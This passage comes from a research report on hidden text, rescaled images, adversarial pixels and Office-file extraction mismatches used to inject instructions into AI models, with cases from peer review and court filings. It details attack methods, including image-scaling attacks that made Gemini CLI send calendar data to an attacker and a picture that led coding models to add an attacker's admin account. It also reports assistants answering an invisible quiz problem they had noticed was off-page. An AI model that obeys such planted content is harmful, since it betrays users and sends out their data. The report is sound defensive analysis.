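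Applying the same two properties to the model's answer instead of X(D) helps locate a fault. If the extracted text is sound but the answer is not, the model introduced the error. The definitions concern claims, so they fit hidden instructions less well. An instruction to praise a document, for example, is neither true nor false.

### Hidden text in academic papers

Most of the documents found outside laboratories that show a person one thing and a model another contain instructions to the model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review*. All were preprints, which authors post online before a journal or conference accepts them. Some scientists had begun to use language models to write their reviews, and the authors evidently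 hoped to get such a review. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal Nature independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 and compared their wording. Ten demanded a favourable review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The remaining three gave the model an outline, with strengths to stress and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same sentences recurred almost word for word in papers by different authors, which suggests that authors copied from one another. Searches of four other preprint sites found none. The true number is probably higher, because an author can plant the text in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper.

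Some defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. But these instructions all favoured the author. Lin replies that an honest trap would make the model do something conspicuous that did not help the author, such as reviewing a different paper.

It's unclear how well the hidden instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own trial, however, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

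Conference organisers have since used the method themselves. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had some of its 2026 reviewers agree not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. For each submission, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. They found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 people, and had a person check each one. They then rejected 497 papers for which these people were the designated reviewers.

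This is the best evidence so far that hidden instructions in PDFs work outside the laboratory. In each of the 795 cases, a model followed an instruction that was invisible on the page, and the person who submitted the result either did not notice or did not care. An attack success rate cannot be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model and escaped detection. In the organisers' own trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But including an odd phrase is harmless, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to praise a bad paper.

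NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did the same in 2026 and met more resistance. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper because he assumed that its authors had planted the text, then withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second. His mistake was understandable, because nothing in the file showed who had added the text. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them about the hidden text not to penalise the papers.

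Conferences have also acted against authors. Philosophy News reports that ICML has banned hidden prompts in submissions, and quotes an unnamed author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing one. Since its 2026 edition, AAAI, a general AI conference, has given every submission an official AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. Screening for hidden text matters more there because authors know a model will read their paper.

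### Hidden text in court filings

The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that a party could write invisible text for the software that summarises briefs for a judge, a year before any American court reported such a case. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes his warning in its report on a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. In July 2026, a man representing himself in that lawsuit filed a motion with tiny white text between the visible passages. The text told any AI model reading the document to agree with him and to help reverse an earlier ruling against him.

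Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without special software. He noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the case on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a law firm's analysis. For *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Koebler (2026) downloaded the filings from the court's website and found the text in them. The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI. After the judge warned him about concealed text, he hid more messages in later filings, which he called a joke.

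The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling, but the judge still punished the attempt. He reasoned that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and that hidden text sends a second message that the other side cannot answer (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). That premise is close to soundness, but it places the duty on the person who writes the document instead of the software that reads it.

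The penalty also suits the problem. The plaintiff must now file everything in person and on paper, and paper has no text layer. If an opponent scans his pages and runs OCR on them, the software will recover only what the ink shows. (The law firm's analysis gets this wrong when it claims that OCR would pick up white text on a white page.)

Judge Spader found no American precedent and looked to Brazil, where a labour court in the state of Pará had fined two lawyers over a similar filing. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at $16,000 and reports that the court's own AI tool flagged the hidden text. In that text, the lawyers requested a superficial reply to their petition that didn't challenge their documents. The court treated this as an attempt to manipulate its own AI, but replying to a petition is the defendant's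 job, so the lawyers may well have intended the text for a model used by the other side. They had little control over which models would read the file.

### The sixth problem

In these cases, the hidden text had an obvious purpose, and a well-trained model might recognise it as an attempt at manipulation. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested hidden text with a less obvious purpose. He and his collaborators wrote an algebra quiz with five questions, an example that needed no answer and an optional challenge. They made two PDFs that looked the same, but the second also contained invisible text, including an extra problem in the same style as the others, t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

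They gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants answered the five questions and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem, factoring it as (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 and giving the correct answers, 3 and 8.

Claude noted that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex made the same observation and added that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions. The invisible text did contain such notes, with separate requests for the solver's identity, a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from the film *The Shining*. Neither assistant complied with any of these requests in its answer sheet.

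Howard ran each combination once, producing four answer sheets, and did not control how either assistant opened the file. The answer sheets show that this can happen, but not how often.

Howard's experiment can be called an attack because he planted the sixth problem on purpose. But a teacher who decided to drop a question and covered it with a white box could accidentally give the assistants the same text, and they could write the same answers.

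The extraction caused a reading error by adding a sixth question to a five-question quiz. A pipeline that supplied only images of the pages would have prevented it. But the error does not fully explain what happened, because both assistants detected that the question was not on the page and answered it anyway.

Obedience is the hardest of the three to judge because the quiz's visible questions are themselves instructions to solve or simplify something, and the user wanted the assistant to follow them. This makes it difficult to apply the usual advice, which Codex followed according to its own output, that a model should treat a document as material to work on and never as a source of instructions. The sixth problem was presented as part of the user's request, whereas the note about a signature competed with it. Howard therefore sees the issue as who gets to define the assignment.

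This failure is probably best described as a reading error followed by a poor decision about the scope of the task. Training models to refuse suspicious commands does little to prevent it, because the sixth problem was not suspicious in itself. The only sign that it didn't belong was its absence from the visible page, and the assistants did not treat that as a reason to leave it out.

The note about the extra problem was a reasonable safeguard on an answer sheet, since a teacher could read it and cross out the answer. But an agent with tools may act before anyone reads its notes. If the clerk asks the firm's agent to pay every item on an invoice, an invisible item in the same format as the rest would look like part of the job. Even if the agent notes that the item doesn't appear on the page, the clerk might not read the note until after the payment.

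## Images: text, resized pictures and altered pixels

An image of a page leaves out invisible text, such as Howard's sixth problem, but a picture can carry an instruction too. People also send agents photographs, screenshots and scans that never had a text layer. An attacker can use such pictures in four ways.

| How the picture carries the instruction | What the person sees | What the model receives | Is there a parser differential? |
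|---|---|---|---|
| Readable words | The words | The same picture | No |
| Words too faint or small to notice | A picture with no obvious words | The same picture | Only if the person counts as a parser |
| Words that appear when software shrinks the picture | The large picture | A different, smaller picture | Yes |
| Altered pixels that form no words | An ordinary picture | The same picture | No |

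LangSec's remedy for a parser differential is to make both sides read the same thing, which achieves nothing if they already do.

### Words that anyone can read

Suppose the supplier's invoice is a photograph, with an instruction in small type along the bottom to pay a different account. The clerk sees the same pixels that the model receives, and both can read the instruction, so this is prompt injection but, strictly speaking, not a hidden instruction. The attack works if the clerk skips the small print, or if the agent fetches the picture itself and nobody looks at it.

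In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well plainly visible text works as an attack. They wrote instructions in bright purple across photographs of everyday scenes and showed them to GPT-4-turbo. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the photograph. Success rates for the 12 wordings they tried ranged from 73% to 100%. GPT-4-turbo was already old when the study appeared in March 2026. The researchers also sent each photograph without any request of their own, so the planted text did not compete with a user's request, as it usually would in an agent.

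Newer models often obey words in a picture less readily than the same words in text, but this protection is weaker than it looks. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that earlier image attacks did much worse than text attacks at making a leading commercial model do real harm. The paper's own attack, which adapts to the target model without access to its internals, succeeded more than 82% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, and more than 47% of the time on GPT-5.5. An attack succeeded if the model revealed personal information or made a malicious tool call when the user had asked for something unrelated. Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack texts had never worked on GPT-5.5, although their tasks were different.

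An instruction in a picture doesn't need words. *Securing Agentic AI*, a post by NVIDIA's security testers, describes rows of symbols and picture puzzles that models interpreted as commands. A filter that searches pictures for text would miss these instructions, even though they are fully visible to a person.

LangSec explains this case poorly, because the viewer program and the model interpret the picture the same way. Poll's idea of unintended parsing fits better. The model reads a sentence in the photograph correctly but then mistakenly treats it as if the user had written it.

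### Words too faint to notice

In October 2023, soon after chat assistants became able to read images, Riley Goodside gave one a seemingly blank white image. It contained instructions in white lettering to ignore the text and mention a sale at a cosmetics chain, and the model did so. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a Chinese-language post on attacks through pictures, recounts this example and a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*. In that study, Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions on medical images, some in black on black to imitate a radiologist's display.

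White text in a PDF can match the page exactly and still reach the model through a text extractor. In an image, letters exist only as differences between pixels, so the attacker has to leave some contrast for the model to detect, and a person might detect it too.

Nagaraja and colleagues measured how making the text harder to see affects the attack's success rate. After testing purple text, they coloured the letters to blend in with the photograph. Their best combination of colour and wording succeeded 64% of the time, while the same colour with plainer wording succeeded 41% of the time. A method that blended each letter into the picture more thoroughly never exceeded 10%, because the model often failed to detect the text. In a separate test with purple lettering, the largest text succeeded in 303 of 800 attempts and the smallest in none.

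The study's abstract gives the 64% success rate for attacks "under stealth constraints". Nagaraja and colleagues imposed those constraints by choosing text colours they considered inconspicuous, and they reported no test of how many people would notice the text.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, July 2026) describes an attack on newer models announced by DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems. In DeepKeep's account of the attack, which it calls InkJect, the attacker leaves a picture in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something using that repository, the model processes the picture along with everything else. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

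DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the company's blog, states that all four followed the hidden instructions in both forms DeepKeep tried. The company's announcement is more cautious, noting that success rates varied between models but giving no figures. The two accounts are compatible if every model obeyed at least once, but neither shows developers how often the attack works. DeepKeep also claims that these models would have refused the same instructions as ordinary text. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and until someone publishes the trials, its finding is best taken as evidence that the attack can work.

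Von Hippel and Miyazono would probably count faint text as a parser differential, since they treated the person reading a file as one of the two parsers. But here the clerk and the model receive identical pixels and differ in what they can pick out. That difference may vary with the brightness of the screen or the clerk's eyesight. Turning up the contrast might reveal the words to the clerk without changing what the model receives.

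One of DeepKeep's two forms does involve a differential between programs. Some companies run OCR on pictures before a model receives them and check the resulting text for suspicious instructions. DeepKeep found that slanted or distorted lettering could defeat the OCR while the model still read it correctly. LangSec predicts this failure, as it does for the scanners that missed malicious pickle files. Using the model as the scanner would remove the differential, but the model might obey the text it was supposed to check.

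### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many services shrink pictures above a certain size before giving them to a model. Reducing a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 leaves one pixel for every sixteen in the original, so the small picture may not resemble the large one.

Image-scaling attacks are older than prompt injection. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) described them, and *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) analysed them and proposed a defence. In this earlier work, the resized picture usually showed a different object or scene in order to fool an image classifier. Once models could read words and call tools, the resized picture could contain an instruction instead.

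*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated this on products already in use. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to the Gemini CLI, a command-line version of Google's assistant. The software shrank the picture, which made the instruction readable, and the model followed it. The agent used its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The Gemini CLI showed no preview of the smaller picture and did not need the user's permission to call Zapier's tools.

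Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (another company's AI product), and Vertex AI Studio, a Google site for developers. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the large picture while the model received the small one. The firm did not report success rates. Because programs shrink pictures in different ways, it had to work out which method each product used before attacking it.

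According to AllMind AI, a site that summarises news for investors, Google did not regard this as a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user must first have switched off a safeguard. Trail of Bits, however, describes the setting that removed the confirmation step as part of the default configuration for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, because the standard way of installing one product can weaken another. Google's answer also covers only what the agent was allowed to do, although the model still received a different image from the one the user saw.

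There is little public sign that vendors have changed this since. Google does not appear to have announced a change to how its products shrink pictures or whether they show users the result. In April 2026 it fixed a serious flaw in the Gemini CLI, but that flaw involved configuration files, which the program now reads only from folders the user has marked as trusted (The Hacker News, 2026).

Trail of Bits made three recommendations:

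- **Limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them.** A recogniser can enforce this, because a picture's dimensions are easy to check before anything else happens. Many phone cameras take pictures about 4,000 pixels wide, though, so a low limit would reject the clerk's photograph of a receipt.
- **Show the user the picture that the model receives.** This should apply to command-line tools as well. It removes the differential, but it does nothing when an agent fetches a picture that nobody is watching for.
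- **Require confirmation for sensitive actions.** Text inside a picture should never be able to start a sensitive tool call by itself. Trail of Bits considers secure design of this kind the strongest defence. It would also help against words that are visible at full size.

The firm advises against simply looking for the safest way to shrink a picture, since attacks are not limited to the common methods.

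In November, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* that how far software shrinks a picture greatly affects whether a model detects text hidden in it. They generated 300 pictures in which words blended into a busy texture such as foliage or woven fabric. They asked four commercial models what text they could see, first in the picture at 512 by 512 pixels and then in a smaller copy. They counted an attack as successful only if the model missed the planted text in the large picture and found it in the small one.

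| Size of the smaller copy | Original pixels for each remaining pixel | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 16 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | About 5 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | About 2 | 5.60% |

At 16 to 1, the same ratio as in the 4,000-pixel example, the method worked less than a third as often as at 64 to 1. The researchers shrank the pictures themselves, so the results do not show how much any vendor's service shrinks them. The results also do not show that a person would have missed the words, because the researchers tested the large picture by checking whether a model reported them. Trail of Bits built its attacks for the particular software in each product, so size might affect them differently.

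The agents read the hidden instructions much more often than they acted on them. Zhao and colleagues put the same pictures on web pages and had two agents browse them. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant action in only 4%. The agent running on GPT-4o reported it in 30.33% and took a relevant action in 3.67%. With comparison pictures from a baseline method, the agents took a relevant action in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively. If each agent saw all 300 pictures, that is 12 cases against 7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 11 against 5 for GPT-4o, differences that could easily be due to chance.

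The same study tested a defence that compares a picture with several smaller versions. It rejects the picture if text that was absent at full size keeps appearing in the smaller versions. On 70 attack pictures, this cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the defence cut the rate from 42.5% to 15%. Standard processing such as blurring or compression made almost no difference. The comparison needs ten views of every picture, which could be slow. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 4%.

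LangSec explains resizing well, because a viewer and a pipeline produce different pictures from the same file. Software can compare the two pictures without knowing what either means to a person. This defence works much like the 2009 study of certificates, except that a disagreement between the pictures is a reason to reject the file.

### Pixel changes that form no words

An attacker can also change a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet alter what a model writes about it. A simplified calculation shows why this is possible. A model processes a picture through a huge number of weighted sums, such as

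w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a pixel value and each w a weight that the model has learned. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the largest possible change to the sum is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million such values. Each change can be too small to see, but the total can be large if all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015 for the mistakes of programs that classify pictures. A modern model does far more than add up pixels, so the formula illustrates the weakness but doesn't predict how any particular model will behave.

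The clearest example is the 2025 study *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, which describes natural-looking pictures that lead a model to give coherent answers about what they show, but with a slant the attacker has chosen, such as political spin. The altered pixels influence the model as an extra instruction would. They also achieved some goals that written instructions could not, so they were evidently doing something other than spelling out a sentence.

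In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (first released in March 2026), Ding, Xia and colleagues combined altered pixels with faint lettering. They developed the alterations on freely available models, then tested the pictures on commercial models whose internals they could not see. They used two tasks, with 100 pictures each. In the first, the model was asked to describe a picture, and the attacker tried to make it recommend an action instead. In the second, the model was asked a question about a picture, and the attacker tried to make it give a fixed wrong answer.

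| Model | Success when describing pictures | Success when answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The scoring was lenient, because a language model judged how close each answer came to the attacker's sentence and any similarity above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.339 over all 100 pictures, so the 74 successes averaged at most about 0.46, and many of them probably conveyed only part of what the attacker wanted. The results for questions are more convincing, because GPT-4o's average similarity of 0.82 implies that nearly all its successes were complete. When Ding and colleagues repeated the description task with 1,000 pictures, the success rates were 64.7% for GPT-4o, 54.4% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Gemini 2.5.

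Most of the effect came from the altered pixels. Removing the faint lettering lowered the success rate on GPT-4o's descriptions from 74% to 54%. The lettering alone had little influence unless the user asked whether the picture contained text. The researchers limited how much each pixel could change, but people might still notice the changes. The trials also measured only what models wrote, not how often such a picture could make an agent misuse a tool.

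LangSec's description of input as a program fits these pictures rather well, since the attacker uses the pixels to steer a computation in a way its designers did not intend. However, LangSec's remedies do not suit this attack, which can still work when the viewer and the pipeline decode the file identically. A recogniser cannot help much either, because every combination of pixel values is a valid picture, including a photograph of a cat that the attacker has altered. To reject the altered photograph and accept the original, the recogniser would need a definition of pictures that mislead the model, and nobody has one.

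Defenders can instead disturb an attacker's altered pixels or train the model to resist them, but both approaches have drawbacks. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao et al. (2026) altered pixels to protect privacy, making models decline to analyse a person's photographs, and the method worked on six models. They then tried to defeat this protection by adding random noise, cleaning the picture with another model, and training models on altered pictures. Each countermeasure only partly weakened the protection and made the models less accurate, less efficient or both.

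## Office files, metadata and mixed-format files

Programs that open an image all start from the same grid of pixels, but a Word document or spreadsheet has several parts, and each program reads only some of them. A photograph file also has several parts, since it usually stores metadata alongside the pixels. A mixed-format file, also called a polyglot, is valid in more than one format, so two programs may read it as different types of file.

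### A package of linked parts

An Office file is a ZIP archive of many smaller files, called parts, which refer to one another. In a Word document, one part holds the body text, while headers, footnotes, comments and styles have their own parts. The standard for these formats is more than 5,000 pages long, according to Li.

When the clerk opens an invoice in Excel, the program builds the visible sheet from the parts. It recalculates formulas, applies each number's display format and leaves out hidden rows. An extractor skips most of this work. According to Li, it has to choose which parts to read, whether to apply the display rules, and how to order text that the page arranges in two dimensions. The standard sometimes leaves these choices open. For example, it sets no reading order for the text boxes on a slide, so each extractor has to use its own.

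### Thirty-one departures from the page

Li tested ten widely used extractors by placing unique marker strings in the parts of test documents that can hold text, then searching the extractors' output for the markers. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person viewing the document would see.

| Format | Places where an extractor passes on text that a person does not see | Places where an extractor drops text that a person sees |
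|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

PowerPoint extractors usually err by including text that a slide show does not display. Microsoft's MarkItDown passed on nine kinds of such text, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the edge of the slide. Word extractors usually err in the other direction, by leaving out visible text. Two of the six that Li tested each omitted six kinds of visible content, among them headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

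A footer that doesn't reach the model can do as much harm as a planted sentence. Li gives the example of a pump manual whose footer states the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi. A model that receives only the body can write a summary in which every sentence is true but the limit is missing, and the reader can't tell from the summary that anything was left out. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary Word documents, 56% had a footer.

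Extractors can also put correctly extracted words in the wrong order, as four of the five PowerPoint extractors did on a test slide with four text boxes. On another slide, a person reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but two common ways of ordering the boxes produce "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who has to pay.

Earlier work, such as *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), tested a chosen set of hiding techniques. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* instead used a language model to go through the standard and list every feature that might make Office and an extractor show different things. The model listed 639 candidates, and the researchers could build test files for only 542. They kept a candidate only if Office displayed the harmless text without the planted text and at least one of 13 extractors passed the planted text on. After they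 removed duplicates and cases outside the study's scope, 21 mechanisms remained, 12 of them in Excel.

The number of extractors that pass on the planted text depends largely on where the file stores it. Fourteen mechanisms, all of which store the text as ordinary content, affected at least two-thirds of the extractors for their format. The other seven affected no more than a third. Switching extractors can make a large difference for Word files, but it helps little for spreadsheets because they keep hidden cells in the same grid as visible ones.

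The change isn't always an improvement. python-docx passed on the planted text for only one of the eight Word mechanisms, the best result of any Word extractor in that study. But it seems safe because it reads so little, and in Li's study it was one of the two extractors that dropped six kinds of visible content. MarkItDown reads much more, and it passed on planted text for 17 of the 21 mechanisms across the three formats. Developers choosing between the two are trading completeness against soundness, in Liu and Ming's terms.

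Developers may also make this choice without noticing. For one Word mechanism, an older release of a converter missed the planted text in every sample, while a newer release of the same converter read it in every sample. A routine update can therefore change what the model receives. Such a change could have wide effects, because the 16 popular open-source projects the researchers surveyed rely by default on a handful of extractors.

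### A budget with two totals

Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet with the same mismatch as the invoice that misled three models. The cell for the total stores the number 1,000,000, along with a display rule that tells Excel to divide by a thousand before showing it:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

The person who opens the file sees $1,000 and may approve the budget on that basis. An extractor that ignores the rule passes on 1,000,000.

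Companies commonly use this rule to present figures in thousands. If a heading says "in thousands", a person correctly reads the displayed 1,000 as a million, which is the number stored in the cell. Without the heading, a person reads $1,000 as $1,000 and approves that figure, while the extractor correctly reports the stored million.

The budget contains no hidden content and no instructions, so a filter for either will find nothing. Comparing the extractor's output with the stored cell won't reveal a problem either, because the two match.

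Even a sensible check by the model can fail. When Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the extracted text of the invoice, the model compared the total with the line items and concluded that they agreed. The extractor had ignored the display rule for the line items as well. If the displayed items a, b and c add up to a total T, then

1,000a + 1,000b + 1,000c = 1,000T

so the inflated figures add up just as well as the displayed ones.

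Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors in Li's test returned the stored number. The seventh, Apache Tika, applied the display rule and returned $1,000. But when *Beyond the Editing Canvas* tried other kinds of display rule, Tika returned the stored value too, so an extractor that supports one display rule may not support others.

Formulas can also make an extractor return a different value from the one Excel displays, because a cell can store both a formula and the result of an earlier calculation. In an example from *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Excel recalculates the formula and displays 57,299, while an extractor that cannot calculate returns the old result, 92,874. All eight spreadsheet extractors in the study returned the old result.

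A recogniser that only checks whether a file is valid would accept these spreadsheets, because they are valid. In the LangSec example of the room bookings, the office had never defined what a repeated label meant. The Office standard does define how a number with a display rule should appear, but most extractors don't implement that part. Li proposes a defence called Prism that does implement it.

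### Four hundred trials on eight products

In October 2026, Li tested whether such files mislead finished products. The trials used five kinds of attack:

- a false claim in text that the ordinary view hides
- a safety limit in a footer
- a number with a display rule
- a slide whose text boxes an extractor may put in the wrong order
- a hidden fragment that reverses the meaning of the visible word next to it

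None of the files contained instructions for the model. Li ran each attack ten times on each of eight products, for a total of 400 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The attacks succeeded in 64% of trials, and every product failed all ten trials of at least one attack.

| Vendor | Chat assistant | Misled | Coding agent | Misled |
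|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | 100% | Antigravity | 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 80% | Claude Code | 24% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 40% | Codex | 82% |

Coding agents are not consistently safer than chat assistants. Google's and Anthropic's coding agents did far better than the same companies' chat assistants, but OpenAI's coding agent did far worse than its chat assistant.

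Their tool calls show that the difference came from how they read the files. Codex and Copilot CLI mostly worked from text returned by a standard extractor, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. Claude's chat assistant, by contrast, has published instructions for opening Office files, and *Beyond the Editing Canvas* reports that these rely on ready-made extractors.

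Unpacking the file helps only if the agent then looks in the right place. Claude Code found the footer every time, but the number formatted to display differently from its stored value misled it in all ten trials. Antigravity missed the footer in all ten trials, but the number misled it only once, and it could report that a cell displayed 1,000 while storing 1,000,000.

The 80% and 24% results for the two Claude products are not directly comparable, because Li gave the products different requests. The chat assistants received only "Summarize this file", while the coding agents received a task suited to each document, such as finding the total due on an invoice. Li also used a language model to score the assistants' answers and fixed rules to score the agents'. The logs make the explanation convincing, but some of the gap could come from these differences in method.

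*Beyond the Editing Canvas* tested three Claude models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, in the same chat application with the same ingestion pipeline. The same 16 of the 21 mechanisms misled all three. It also compared GLM's web chat with its developer service. Both advertised the Chinese model GLM 5.2, but the web chat was exposed to five mechanisms that the developer service was not.

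Li concludes that an attack's success depends on how the file reaches the model, not on the model itself. In an agent, however, the model may choose how it receives the file. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users pick the model behind its assistant. Every model began with extracted text. With only the model changed, the attacks misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial and Grok 4.6 in none, because Grok also had the rendered document examined as an image.

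The 64% figure is an average over five attacks that Li selected, with only a few documents for each, so it doesn't measure how likely a malicious file is to succeed against a product. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* used more varied material, with 210 documents based on excerpts from real financial reports. In 8,400 trials on four developer services, the models repeated the planted claim between 48% and 76% of the time, depending on the service. When the researchers removed the planted content and asked the same questions, none of 840 answers contained the claim. The study's averages don't predict real-world success rates either, because they weight all 21 mechanisms equally, which no real attacker would do.

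### Text about the document

Metadata is text that describes a document or something in it, such as the author's name or a caption stored inside a photograph. People rarely look at it, so it is an obvious place to plant an instruction. Whether the instruction reaches a model depends on the kind of metadata and on the pipeline that processes the file.

Alternative text describes a picture for people who cannot see it. Only two of the nine Word extractors in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* included it in their output, but one of them is the converter that Claude's chat application uses for Word files. When false claims were planted in the alternative text, all three Claude models repeated them as facts.

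An extractor may discard a web page's alternative text before it reaches a model. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. Saxton planted six instructions for AI readers in the page, then asked his own agents about the bins in three different ways. The extractor kept only the page's text, so two of the instructions, one in an HTML comment and one in a picture's alternative text, never reached a model. The other four arrived looking like ordinary page text, although a visitor could have seen only one of them. The agents gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them.

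This example involved a single page and one man's home system, so it shows that a pipeline can drop comments and alternative text, not that pipelines usually do. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes a case where comments do get through. Developers often give an agent "skills", files of recommended procedures for particular jobs. A person reading the formatted version does not see the comments, but the agent receives the raw text. The agent also treats a skill as guidance to follow, so a comment planted in one has more authority than a line on a web page.

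People do put instructions in these places. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of real websites, counted 674 injections in comments and 221 in metadata elements, together about 12% of the injections in the body of pages. It also found a few in alternative text. These counts measure what website owners planted, and an extractor like Saxton's would have discarded the injections in comments before any model saw them.

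According to Li, several PowerPoint extractors include speaker notes in their output, and some Excel extractors include cell comments. Neither Office study tested whether a product would repeat or obey this text. The studies also disagree on whether speaker notes count as hidden. Li classes them as invisible because the audience at a slide show does not see them, while *Beyond the Editing Canvas* excludes them because PowerPoint shows them to anyone editing the file. Both definitions are reasonable, since what a person sees depends on what they are doing with the file.

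There is less evidence about document properties, such as title and author. Li lists them among the places where an Office file can hold text, but neither study tested them in a product.

Photographs usually carry metadata, such as the date, the camera and a caption. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, says that Claude receives no metadata from the images passed to it, and OpenAI's guide to images says that its models receive neither metadata nor original file names.

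These statements apply to pictures sent directly to the model. A developer may instead run them through a converter first, such as MarkItDown. A copy of MarkItDown's description on the software index ecosyste.ms lists image metadata among the things it turns into text for language models. A model could therefore receive a caption field as ordinary text, without the picture. Li's study excludes image files, so it does not show how often this happens or what a model would do with the caption.

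Metadata can carry planted text, but a firm that blocked every file containing metadata would lose most of its slides. In Li's sample of 312 presentations from public sources, 71% had speaker notes, so a firm cannot judge a sender by their presence alone. Hidden text appeared in 7% of ordinary Word documents, and 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* gives more support to simple screening. In samples of 2,000 spreadsheets, 2,000 Word documents and 263 presentations, 16 of its 21 mechanisms appeared in fewer than 2% of files, and six of those did not appear at all. Alerts for mechanisms this rare would at least leave a manageable number of files to inspect. But rarity depends on where the files come from. Hidden sheets were among the mechanisms found in fewer than 2% of files, while Li found them in 6% of spreadsheets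 in a sample drawn largely from government sources. A firm would need to measure how common the mechanisms are in its own files before relying on either figure, and it would still have to read the flagged text to tell whether it was harmless.

### Files that are valid in two formats

A mixed-format file fits more than one format, so programs may not all identify it as the same type, unlike the Word documents, web pages and photographs discussed so far. Security researchers know these files mainly as a way to get past malware scanners. A scanner usually identifies a file's format and then runs the checks designed for that format. If it stops at the first format that fits, it may never run the checks for the other.

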